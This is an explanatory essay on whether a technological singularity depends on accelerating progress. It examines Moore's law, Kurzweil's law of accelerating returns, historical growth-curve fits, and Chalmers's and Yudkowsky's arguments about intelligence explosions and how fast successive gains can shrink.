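# Does a technological singularity require accelerating progress, and what does Moore's law have to do with it?

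## What a singularity, Moore's law and accelerating growth are

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which artificial intelligence (AI), or possibly some other technology, produces minds far more capable than human ones, with consequences that are hard to foresee. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Some writers think trends like Moore's law are leading to the singularity. Others think an AI that could design better AI would be enough to bring it about, however fast chips had been improving beforehand. Sceptics doubt that growth will ever be fast enough. They disagree partly about facts and partly because they use the words "singularity", "Moore's law" and "accelerating" in different ways.

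Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) quotes two early versions of the idea. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine far better than every human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, since that is intellectual work too. It could therefore build a better machine than any human could, that machine could build a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

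Sandberg takes accelerated technological change to be the common theme of Ulam's remark and Good's argument. It is the theme of Ulam's remark, but Good's argument has no premise about acceleration. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who brought the word "singularity" into use, noticed this difference. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas Vinge saw the creation of superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity.

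### Which senses of "singularity" include acceleration

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three senses of the word. In the loose sense, a singularity is any case where accelerating technological change has unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, it is a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. Chalmers prefers what he calls the core sense, an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, in which each generation of AI designs a more capable one. This sense doesn't require anything to become infinite or computers to get faster. He suggests the process might produce a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. From here on, "singularity" with no qualifier means the core sense.

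Chalmers mentions faster computers because a separate argument, for a "speed explosion", leads to a similar conclusion. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set it out in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and the designers of new chips are programs running on the latest ones. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one calendar year, the next two take six months, and so on, and the whole infinite series fits into four years. This argument has something like Moore's law as a premise, because it assumes that a fixed amount of design work keeps doubling computing speed. Good's argument has no such premise, and Chalmers points out that either explosion could in principle happen without the other.

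Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, uses "singularity" only in the strict sense of an infinite change in some observable quantity within a finite time, and "intelligence explosion" for a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond human level. His terms are tidier than Chalmers's, but he uses the better-known one for something hardly anyone expects. Hutter himself thinks the laws of physics will probably rule it out, and Sandberg reports that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible.

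In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, divided the singularity's advocates into three schools, each with a core claim and a bolder strong claim. The accelerating-change school, in which he places the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that new technology helps produce more technology, so technological change speeds up. Its strong claim is that this change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, from which one can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. Vinge's event-horizon school holds that technology will soon improve on human intelligence, making the future stranger than any new gadget could. Its strong claim is that the future then becomes absolutely unpredictable, because working out what a superior mind will do requires being as intelligent as it is.

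Good and Yudkowsky belong to the intelligence-explosion school. They reason that intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. Their strong claim is that this loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Yudkowsky adds that progress need not follow a smooth exponential.

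He objected to people who mix the strong claims together. Anyone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to forecast the world of 2099 contradicts the event-horizon school, which holds that no such forecast is possible. They also contradict the intelligence-explosion school, which expects progress to run faster than the old curve once the researchers are no longer human. A steady trend in chips might help us predict when AI will reach human level, but not what happens next if an intelligence explosion follows.

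Another definition, given by Amnon Eden and colleagues in the essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), includes acceleration. The philosopher David Thorstad adopts it in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Under this definition, a singularity hypothesis is the claim that the growth of a specified quantity will accelerate and that this accelerated growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. Thorstad's quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents, but other writers have chosen different ones. In *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), Eden lists intelligence, computations per second per dollar and economic growth among the candidates. He also adds superintelligence as a separate part of the definition, which he and his colleagues had earlier left out because they took it as implied.

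Eden's claim that every careful account of a singularity by the middle of this century fits the formula seems too strong. Chalmers's core sense does not mention a rising rate of growth, and Sandberg, whose survey lists nine meanings of the term, describes a "linear singularity" in which nothing has to accelerate. Human intelligence stays where it is, while machine intelligence starts very low, rises by the same amount each year, crosses the narrow human range and keeps going. Onlookers might well perceive a sudden leap despite the steady growth, because people are more sensitive to differences near the human level than to differences far below it. Whether this would be a singularity in the core sense depends on who designs the machines, but either way some machines would end up more intelligent than any human.

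The loose sense, the accelerating-change school and the formula of Eden and his colleagues therefore all include acceleration by definition. The strict sense implies it, because nothing can become infinite by a fixed date without speeding up. The core sense does not require acceleration, and neither do the event-horizon and intelligence-explosion schools, though their members may predict it. AISafety.info, an introductory site about AI risk, calls the use of "singularity" inconsistent and notes that people who work on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that humans intend) no longer use the word much.

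### What Moore's law counts

Moore's law comes from *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), an article about cost that Gordon Moore wrote while running research at Fairchild Semiconductor. Moore explains that putting more components on a chip makes each component cheaper, until so many chips come out faulty that the cost per component rises again. At any given time, then, there is a number of components per chip at which each component costs least. In 1965 that number was 50. Moore observed that it had been doubling roughly every year, saw no reason for the doubling to stop for at least ten years, and projected that the number would reach 65,000 by 1975.

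In 1975 Moore, by then at Intel, examined the sources of the 65,000-fold increase implied by annual doubling since 1959. *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) attributes a factor of about 20 to larger chips and about 32 to finer lines, which together make 640. The remaining factor of about 100 had come from "circuit and device cleverness", such as leaving less of the surface to the gaps and wiring between working components. Moore thought this source was nearly exhausted and might yield another factor of four at most, so he forecast that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. People now mean this two-year version when they speak of Moore's law, so the familiar law began as a forecast that growth would slow from 100% a year to about 41%.

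Moore's law forecast transistor counts well. Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* gives averages of 2,308 transistors per microprocessor in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021, which is a doubling every 2.03 years. The law is an observation about a trend, not a law of nature (Our World in Data, *What is Moore's Law?*, 2023).

Computer users care mostly about speed and cost, which for a long time improved alongside transistor counts, and writers often call that improvement Moore's law too. Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs each second, rose as transistors shrank. IEEE's *Exponential Computer-performance Scaling* reports that when engineers shrank a chip's features by some factor, transistor density rose by the square of that factor, the transistors switched faster by the same factor, and the power used per unit of area stayed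 about constant. Halving the size thus gave four times as many transistors in the same space, each switching twice as fast, for about the same power. This went on until the early 2000s, but nothing in Moore's law guarantees that speed will rise with density.

Price-performance is the computation per second that a given sum of money buys. It depends on transistor counts, but also on how well engineers use the transistors and what manufacturers charge, so it can change at a different rate than transistor counts do. Total computing power in use also depends on how many chips are in use. A company can double its computing power by doubling its number of chips, even if the chips themselves don't improve.

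Using the term "Moore's law" loosely can change a forecast. Transistor counts doubled about every two years, but according to Our World in Data, the computing capacity of computers doubled every 1.5 years between 1975 and 2009. Hutter uses the 1.5-year figure and attributes it to Moore's law. Over thirty years, that figure gives twenty doublings instead of fifteen, which makes the forecast 32 times as high.

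### Four kinds of growth and two meanings of "accelerating"

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies the quantity by the same factor in every period, so the percentage rate is constant and each doubling takes the same time. In super-exponential growth, the percentage rate itself keeps rising. Singular growth is an extreme form of super-exponential growth in which the quantity would pass every finite level by a fixed date, and hyperbolic growth is the usual example. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, stresses the difference between singular growth and other super-exponential growth, which a common way of modelling self-improving AI conflates. The table shows four made-up quantities that all start at 1.

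| Year | Linear: adds 1 each year | Exponential: doubles each year | Super-exponential: multiplies by 2, then 4, then 8, and so on | Singular: 5 divided by the years left until year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 64 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 1,024 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 32,768 | no finite value |

The singular quantity trails all the others for nearly four years. It grows by 25% in the first year, 33% in the second, 50% in the third and 100% in the fourth, and it overtakes the super-exponential quantity only about 80 minutes before the end of the fifth year. Early figures can therefore be a poor guide to the kind of growth that produced them. People who use such models generally expect the model to stop fitting the real quantity before the predicted value becomes infinite, perhaps after a very large rise.

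Whether exponential growth is accelerating depends on how growth is measured. Thorstad separates absolute growth, the amount a quantity gains, from relative growth, the percentage it gains. A quantity that goes from 1 to 2 and then from 2 to 4 in equal periods is speeding up in absolute terms but growing steadily in relative terms. Moore's law describes this kind of growth. At the average pace, the first doubling after 1971 added about 2,300 transistors to a chip, and the last doubling before 2021 added about 29 billion. Both were 100% increases over the same length of time, which is why the trend is a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

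Moore's law is therefore an example of accelerating progress in absolute terms, but not in relative terms. This matters because some arguments for a singularity depend on a rising percentage growth rate, and under steady doubling that rate stays constant. Thorstad notes that the most common model of an intelligence explosion is hyperbolic growth, which accelerates in both absolute and relative terms.

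Another difficulty is that nobody agrees on the units of intelligence. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players. But Elo ratings are logarithms of an underlying measure of strength, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses this example to show that the same progress can be linear on one reasonable scale and exponential on another. Singular growth remains singular on a logarithmic scale, because if a quantity passes every finite level by some date, so does its logarithm. For slower growth, the claim that AI is becoming more intelligent at an accelerating rate has no definite meaning unless a scale is specified.

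### Three ways in which acceleration might be necessary

Whether a singularity requires accelerating progress may be a question of definition. Eden and his colleagues define the term so that machines overtaking humanity at a steady pace would not count as a singularity, however far ahead they got. Under Chalmers's definition they could count, provided that AI was designing the AI. No measurement can settle which definition is better, and the choice matters little to someone who wants to know what will happen.

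Or it may be a claim that a singularity requires a prior trend, meaning accelerating technological progress before AI can do AI research. Moore's law is the standard candidate, in the absolute sense of "accelerating". Such a trend could help cause a singularity, if human-level AI needs hardware that only decades of doubling can provide. It could also be evidence of when a singularity will happen. Vinge used it this way, relying largely on the steady improvement of hardware when he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. If the improvement had stopped in 1994, he would have had much less reason for those dates, but he would still have meant the same thing by a singularity.

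The claim may also concern later acceleration, which is a rise in the growth rate of AI progress after AI has taken over AI research. Vinge expected this too, and thought progress would be much more rapid once greater-than-human intelligence was driving it. Expecting later acceleration doesn't show that a singularity depends on it, since machines might rise far above human level at a constant rate if they had long enough. Progress can also become faster without its rate continuing to rise. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers a case in which AI research runs ten times as fast as it did under humans. The growth rate steps up once and the curve keeps its old shape, but each year brings what would have been a decade of progress.

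## The view that the singularity is where an accelerating trend leads

The oldest statement of this view is a sentence about accelerating progress and an approaching singularity in Ulam's obituary *John von Neumann* (1958). It is Ulam's summary of a conversation with von Neumann, and he doesn't record who said what, although later writers often quote it as von Neumann's words. The sentence doesn't mention intelligent machines, and Ulam gave no measurements or date.

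Ray Kurzweil later supplied all of these. He thinks the singularity is the steep part of a trend that began long before computers, and that the trend's past shows roughly when the singularity will arrive.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. He argues that both speed up because each stage supplies the tools for the next. Computers are his clearest example. In a contribution to Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he wrote that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but that by 2004 computers were working out many details of their successors' designs. If twice as much computing power lets engineers improve computers twice as fast, computing power grows exponentially.

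Kurzweil adds a second feedback loop. As computers become better value, people invest more in improving them. The computer industry of the 1940s was a handful of projects, but by the time of *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) its revenue was more than a trillion dollars a year. Kurzweil argues that growing investment makes computing power grow by a larger percentage each year, which he calls double exponential growth.

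Kurzweil's 2001 essay includes a small mathematical model of the two loops. Computing power per dollar is proportional to the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the total computing power in use. If spending on computers is constant, computing power grows exponentially, doubling at a steady pace. If spending also grows exponentially, computing power grows double exponentially. (The solution Kurzweil prints grows more slowly than that because of an algebra error, but his equations do have a doubly exponential solution.) In this model, the percentage growth rate rises only because spending rises.

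Any single way of making computers improves along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off as it runs out of room for improvement. Kurzweil calls each such method a paradigm, and he holds that when one is exhausted another takes over, so that growth continues. To show this, he plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. They belonged to five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relay machines, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. By his estimate, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. His line curved upwards on a logarithmic chart, where steady exponential growth would have been a straight line.

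Moore's law describes only the fifth of these paradigms, so Kurzweil never thought the singularity depended on the law continuing. In 2001 he expected the law to end by 2019, when the parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide. Three-dimensional circuits would then become the sixth paradigm.

Kurzweil thinks most people miss this because they assume progress will continue at the pace they are used to. His best example is the Human Genome Project. In 1990 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the genome, and sceptics thought the whole would take a century or more. But if output doubles every year, fourteen years are enough, and the project did finish slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. Applying the same reasoning to technology as a whole, Kurzweil estimates that the rate at which new paradigms appear doubles every decade. He concludes that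 the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Doubling every decade gives only about 15,000 years, but he also expects the doublings to come faster.

### How Kurzweil reaches 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil's first date is for human-level AI. In 2005 he predicted that by the end of the 2020s computers would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse so well that judges can't tell it from a person. He expected personal computers to have enough processing power by about 2020. The software would come from copying the brain's methods, which he thought scientists would understand by the mid-2020s because the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year. The date therefore depends on trends in both computing power and brain scanning, and Kurzweil says that powerful hardware would not be enough without the software.

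Kurzweil calculates the second date, for the singularity itself, from computing capacity. He takes 10¹⁶ calculations per second as enough to reproduce what a human brain does, so ten billion brains come to 10²⁶. He expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s. By then the world would be spending about $1 trillion a year on computers, a billion times $1,000, so each year's new computers would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He rejected the early 2030s because a year's new computers would then only roughly match all human brains, which he did not consider a profound enough change.

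Kurzweil's date of 2045 depends on the threshold he chose, since nothing special happens to the curve that year. If he had chosen a thousand times human capacity instead of a billion, his figures would have put the singularity in about 2036. His 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer* keeps both 2029 and 2045. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he presents the exponential trend as proof that the singularity is inevitable.

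The 2045 date also requires growth to speed up in percentage terms. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. Getting from there to 10²⁶ takes thirty doublings, and he allows about fourteen years, or less than six months per doubling. In 2005 he thought the doubling time was about a year. If it stayed at a year, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second in the early 2060s. If it were two years, as in Moore's law, that would happen in the early 2090s. Steady exponential growth would therefore still lead to the event Kurzweil describes, but decades later.

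Kurzweil doesn't expect anything to become infinite by 2045. He defines the singularity as technological change so rapid and profound that it ruptures human history, and he says growth rates will look vertical to unenhanced humans but remain finite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* reports that in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, he preferred the equation dA/dt = kA log A, where A measures technological capability, dA/dt is how fast it increases, and k is a constant. The percentage growth rate, k log A, rises with A, but too slowly for A to become infinite by any fixed date. Kurzweil favoured this result because he couldn't see how a finite world could contain infinite knowledge. In the epilogue to *The Singularity Is Near*, however, he speculated that if future minds could create new universes, intelligence might eventually exceed any finite level.

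Kurzweil's account also includes something like Good's intelligence explosion. He imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times as intelligent as today's and thinking a thousand times as fast, who would use their abilities to make themselves even more intelligent. Kurzweil sees this as the latest stage of a very old process in which the products of each stage have always helped to make the next.

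### Curves fitted to population and economic output

Other writers found acceleration in records that go back much further than computers. The earliest of these studies is *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960). Biologists usually assumed that a population's growth slows as it becomes crowded. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that humans might be different because they can communicate and cooperate. A larger population would then be better at overcoming natural hazards, so it would grow faster.

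They fitted a formula based on this idea to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The best fit was almost exactly hyperbolic, with the percentage growth rate nearly proportional to the number of people. Each doubling took about half the time remaining until a fixed date, when the population would become infinite. The formula put that date in late 2026, give or take five and a half years, and typically missed the historical estimates by only about 7%. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used it to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

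They named the day as Friday, 13 November 2026, von Foerster's birthday, and the University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020) calls the formula "tongue-in-cheek". But the formula did fit the population data, and they used it to argue for limiting family size. The formula gave a population of 96 billion for 2025, when the actual figure was 8.2 billion. The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations estimates.

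| Year | Von Foerster's formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

The prediction's margin of error runs until 2032, but the formula has already failed. Population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%, whereas the formula required 14% in 2020. The failure took a long time to show because a curve can keep matching a total long after the process that produced it has changed. Willms pointed out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, when the growth rate had been falling for about a quarter of a century.

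In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave a fuller explanation of the earlier acceleration. More people have more ideas, the ideas improve technology, and better technology supports more people. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the population's growth rate over the last million years was roughly proportional to its size, and Kremer's equations produced hyperbolic growth in both population and productivity. Kremer also tested the idea by comparing separate regions, rather than by fitting a curve to world totals. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from Eurasia and Africa. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have made more technological progress while separated, and by 1500 they had. Kremer did not forecast an infinite population, because in his model people who become rich enough have fewer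 children.

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2020, applied a similar idea to world economic output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Roodman's model included random shocks, so it gave a range of possible futures instead of a single curve. In the median one, output became infinite in 2047. Roodman did not believe this would literally happen, but he took it as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than the steady growth of recent decades suggests. However, growth in those decades was slower than his model would have predicted.

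Roodman's date is close to Kurzweil's 2045, but the agreement is weak evidence for either date, because Roodman's is when a quantity becomes infinite and Kurzweil's is when a finite quantity passes a level he chose.

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), by the economist Robin Hanson, fits two million years of world output with three periods of steady exponential growth instead of a hyperbola. The periods were based on hunting, farming and industry, and growth accelerated at the transitions between them. Output grew roughly a hundred times as fast in each period as in the one before, and multiplied by a few hundred before the next took over. Hanson thought this weakly suggested that another period might begin within a century, with the economy doubling in days instead of years.

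### S-curves and the choice of milestones

Kurzweil charted milestones in evolution and technology to show that change was accelerating before computers existed. He plotted how long ago each one happened against the time until the next. Two billion years passed between the origin of life and the first complex cells, but only fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The points lie close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

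To answer the objection that he could have picked milestones that fit the trend, Kurzweil plotted fifteen lists compiled by other people, including Carl Sagan and the editors of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and found the same pattern. The pattern also appeared when the physicist Theodore Modis grouped the entries into 28 milestones.

The extra lists make it unlikely that Kurzweil's personal choices produced the line, but they don't rule out a bias that all the compilers share. People know recent history in more detail than ancient history, so they tend to include more events from recent times. The chart's design also favours the result, because the gap between one milestone and the next can't be longer than the time since the earlier one, so a recent milestone can only have a short gap after it. Someone who compiled such a list in 1900 would probably have found that the gaps shrank towards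 1900.

Even if we accept the line, it doesn't support Kurzweil's law. In both of his examples, the gap between two milestones is about half the time from the earlier one to the date of the chart. If that pattern held throughout, infinitely many milestones would crowd together at the date of the chart, about 2005. That would be singular growth, whereas under Kurzweil's law the rate of change doubles every decade and never becomes infinite.

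Modis, by contrast, concluded from his 28 milestones that change would soon begin to slow down. He argued that natural growth follows S-curves and that Kurzweil had mistaken the first half of one for an exponential. When Modis fitted an S-curve to the milestones, the present was close to the steepest point, after which growth slows.

An exponential curve and an S-curve are hard to tell apart early on. On the logistic, the standard S-curve, a quantity at 1% of its ceiling grows at 99% of the rate it would have with no ceiling, and at 10% it still grows at 90% of that rate. Early data can therefore hardly show whether there is a ceiling, let alone how high it is. This weakens any forecast that extends an exponential curve far beyond the data. It also weakens Modis's claim that we are near the middle of an S-curve, since his data are too rough to show this and his milestones, like everyone else's,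 are biased towards recent events.

### Whether new paradigms keep the trend going

Kurzweil accepts that S-curves are common and calls Moore's law one. He answers critics who say that exponential growth always runs out by arguing that a new paradigm takes over when the old one is exhausted. Rabbits in a new habitat multiply until they run out of food, but he thinks technology depends mainly on its own growing stock of tools and on human ingenuity, and that neither will run short this century.

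The answer fits the history of computing up to 2001. By then, one technology had replaced another four times without interrupting the growth. But four replacements are not many, and nothing in Kurzweil's argument guarantees that the next technology will be ready in time or will improve as quickly. The argument is also hard to test, because one can always describe a slowdown as a pause before the next paradigm. The record of chips since 2001 is better evidence than the general claim.

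World population also followed a trend that survived several technological revolutions. This made Von Foerster and colleagues confident that technology would go on supporting the growing population for at least three more generations. So far they have been right about the technology, since food production has grown faster than the population. But the population stopped following the trend because people chose to have fewer children. That reason had nothing to do with the limits of any technology, and no one could have found it by studying the trend.

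In his essay *1960* (2019), Scott Alexander argues that technological progress depended on a growing number of people having ideas, so the fall in population growth after 1960 cancelled a singularity that was on its way. Before then, extra wealth supported extra people, some of whom made discoveries. Afterwards the world kept getting richer, but the extra wealth no longer produced people at the old rate. Alexander suggests that AI could restore the connection, because money could then buy artificial researchers directly.

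This is a better answer to the critics than saying that a new paradigm always turns up, because it explains what broke and what might repair it. Hanson's growth modes offer another answer. If history consists of long periods of steady growth separated by sudden jumps, the slower growth since the 1960s doesn't show that another jump is impossible. But it is hard to predict a third jump from two earlier ones, and Hanson's forecast was suitably cautious.

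Hanson's and Alexander's answers both weaken the view that the singularity is where an accelerating trend leads. In Hanson's account, growth is steady before a jump, so we wouldn't expect acceleration beforehand. In Alexander's, the old acceleration ended more than sixty years ago, and AI could start a new one even though the trend before it had been slowing. The long record of acceleration is still evidence that growth can speed up when more output leads to more researchers. That is a reason to ask whether AI can do research, but the mechanism doesn't require computing power or anything else to have been accelerating when AI begins.

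## The view that self-improving AI is enough and no trend is needed

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is only a few sentences long and easy to accept or reject without noticing what it assumes. Chalmers restated it as three premises and a conclusion, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

### Chalmers's three premises

The equivalence premise is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The extension premise is that AI more intelligent than any human will soon follow. The amplification premise is that this AI will soon lead to superintelligence, which is AI far beyond human level. Chalmers adds to each premise the condition that nothing, such as a nuclear war or a ban on research, stops intelligent systems from using their abilities. He allows centuries for the first step, and by "soon" he means within decades.

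The premises don't mention Moore's law or any other trend, and Chalmers assumes very little about trends in arguing for them. In support of the equivalence premise, he argues that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argues that if evolution could produce human intelligence without foresight, engineers should be able to produce it too. Both arguments assume that science will keep advancing, but not that it will speed up. In a later reply to critics, Chalmers allowed the rest of this century for simulating brain cells and their connections, another century for the brain's remaining structure, and a third century for the body and its surroundings.

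He supports the extension premise by arguing that people can improve most methods of making AI, just as they can improve almost any program. He does appeal to a trend when he points out that computer products soon become obsolete, but steady improvement would be enough to make them so.

He supports the amplification premise by mathematical induction. Let AI₁ be the first AI more intelligent than any human, let AI₀ be its designer, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. Since AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀, it can design a better system than AI₀ could, one that exceeds AI₁ by at least δ. Call this system AI₂. By the same reasoning, AI₂ can design an AI₃, and so on. If every system in the series can design the next, the series eventually reaches superintelligence.

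The induction works even if intelligence rises in equal steps. Suppose AI₁ is 10% more intelligent than the best human, and each later system adds the same amount. Growth is then linear, and the series reaches a hundred times human level after 990 generations. The induction includes no assumption about how long a generation takes, so it supports the claim that superintelligence would follow, but not that it would do so soon.

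To support "soon", Chalmers adds the premise that the new systems would run on hardware much faster than the brain. According to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), a typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, whereas a computer can carry out a billion operations one after another in one second. Chips would keep this advantage even if they never improved again, so the premise does not depend on how quickly they improve.

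However, faster components don't guarantee faster thinking, because an AI might need an enormous number of operations for each thought. Even if an AI does think faster, a fixed speed advantage shortens every generation by the same factor. Each generation will be shorter than the last only if something else keeps improving, such as the hardware in a speed explosion.

### Many paths to the same outcome

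In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon say they do not assume that Moore's law will continue, that hardware sets the pace of software, or that faster computers think faster. They also don't assume that technological trends are exponential, or even that AI progress will speed up rather than slow down. They still conclude that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and a good chance that an intelligence explosion would follow it. Their chapter appeared in *Singularity Hypotheses*, the collection in which Eden and his colleagues made acceleration part of the definition.

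Muehlhauser and Salamon don't need these assumptions because they think many paths lead to an intelligence explosion. They compare it to eyes, which evolved many times in separate lineages. Human-level AI might come from better algorithms, more computing power, more data or a better understanding of the brain, so slower progress in chips would hinder only some of the paths. They add that people tend to underestimate the probability of outcomes that can come about in many ways.

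This is a good argument as long as the paths don't all depend on the same thing. If five independent paths each had a one in five chance of success, there would be about a two in three chance that at least one succeeded. But if all five also required a condition that had an even chance of being true, the overall chance could not exceed one half, however many paths there were.

The paths share only a weak assumption about growth before human-level AI. Yudkowsky imagines two lines on a graph. One shows the computing power needed to build human-level AI, which falls as people learn more about how to build it. The other shows the computing power available, which has been rising. Human-level AI becomes possible when the lines cross. Better knowledge could still close the gap if chips stopped improving, and more computing power might close it if knowledge stopped improving. So progress can be slow,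 or even slowing down, as long as it doesn't stop before the lines cross.

Once AI can design AI, the argument needs a stronger assumption: that later systems will keep producing large enough gains in their successors, however the first one was built. Muehlhauser and Salamon say that an intelligence explosion can gather momentum once it has begun, which sounds like acceleration. Their refusal to assume accelerating progress therefore makes most sense as a claim about the period before AI does the research.

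There may be several paths at this stage too. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes three feedback loops, in which AI improves its own software, chip technology, or chip production. Forethought thinks each loop could drive accelerating progress by itself, so if gains in software ran out, the other two might continue. An intelligence explosion would still need gains to hold up in at least one loop.

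### How quickly the gains can shrink

Chalmers calls his version of this assumption the proportionality thesis. It is the claim that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If one generation is 10% more intelligent than its designer, it can design a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself.

If each generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the one before, starting from human level, the 49th generation is the first to exceed a hundred times human intelligence (1.1^49 ≈ 107). If every generation takes the same time, this is ordinary exponential growth, so no later acceleration is necessary.

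Chalmers also considers gains that fall from 10% to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Even infinitely many of these improvements would raise intelligence by only about 21% in total. The table shows these two cases and three others, all starting at human level with a first gain of 10%.

| Gains after the first 10% | Highest level the series approaches (human level = 1) | Generations needed to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|
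| Always 10% | No limit | 49 |
| Each is 98% of the one before | About 131 | 144 |
| Each is 97% of the one before | About 26 | Never |
| Each is half of the one before | About 1.21 | Never |
| 10% divided by the generation number: 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on | No limit | About 60 billion billion |

The gains can shrink only slightly from one step to the next. With a first gain of 10%, the series reaches a hundred times human level only if each gain is at least about 98% as large as the one before. A larger first gain leaves more room. If it were 50%, each later gain could be 9% smaller than the one before and the series would still reach that level. The series in the last row has no limit, but it grows too slowly for this to matter in practice.

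Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes the same problem by analogy with nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Yudkowsky applies k to AI by asking how much further improvement results when an AI uses one improvement to look for more. He calls the outcome a "fizzle" if k is well below 1, "combustion" if it is slightly above 1, and an "explosion" if it is far above 1.

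If we apply k to percentage gains, steady gains of 10% correspond to a k of 1, and the gains in the second row of the table correspond to a k of 0.98. Chalmers's conclusion can therefore be true even when k is slightly below 1, because superintelligence is a finite distance away. A k above 1 means that the percentage gains grow from one generation to the next. So Yudkowsky's explosion, unlike Chalmers's singularity, requires progress to accelerate later, unless each generation takes correspondingly longer.

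Chalmers gives only an informal argument that the gains will hold up, which is that small differences in design ability can make a large difference to the results. His example is the computing pioneer Alan Turing, whose abilities were not so far above an average person's, but who designed a computer where an average person would have designed nothing of importance. The example shows that better designers can sometimes do far more, but not that they can keep raising the intelligence of their successors, since Turing's computers were much less intelligent than Turing. Thorstad, among others, rejects the proportionality thesis.

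The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that ever smaller improvements might approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument rules this out because it defines every step as a gain of at least δ. The reply is logically correct, but it leaves open whether later systems could achieve such gains. Chalmers agrees that this is the crucial issue, and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 responses to his article focused on the proportionality thesis.

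He also repeats a parody of Good's argument from a teacher in one of his audiences. Suppose we could train a "superteacher", better at teaching than any existing teacher. Since training teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could train even better ones, leading to a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone would believe this, because a teacher who is 10% better probably can't make pupils 10% better at teaching, and human brains limit what any pupil can learn. The comparison doesn't refute Good, because AI designers can change the system that does the learning and teachers can't. But it does show that a feedback loop is not enough without a reason to expect large gains from each cycle.

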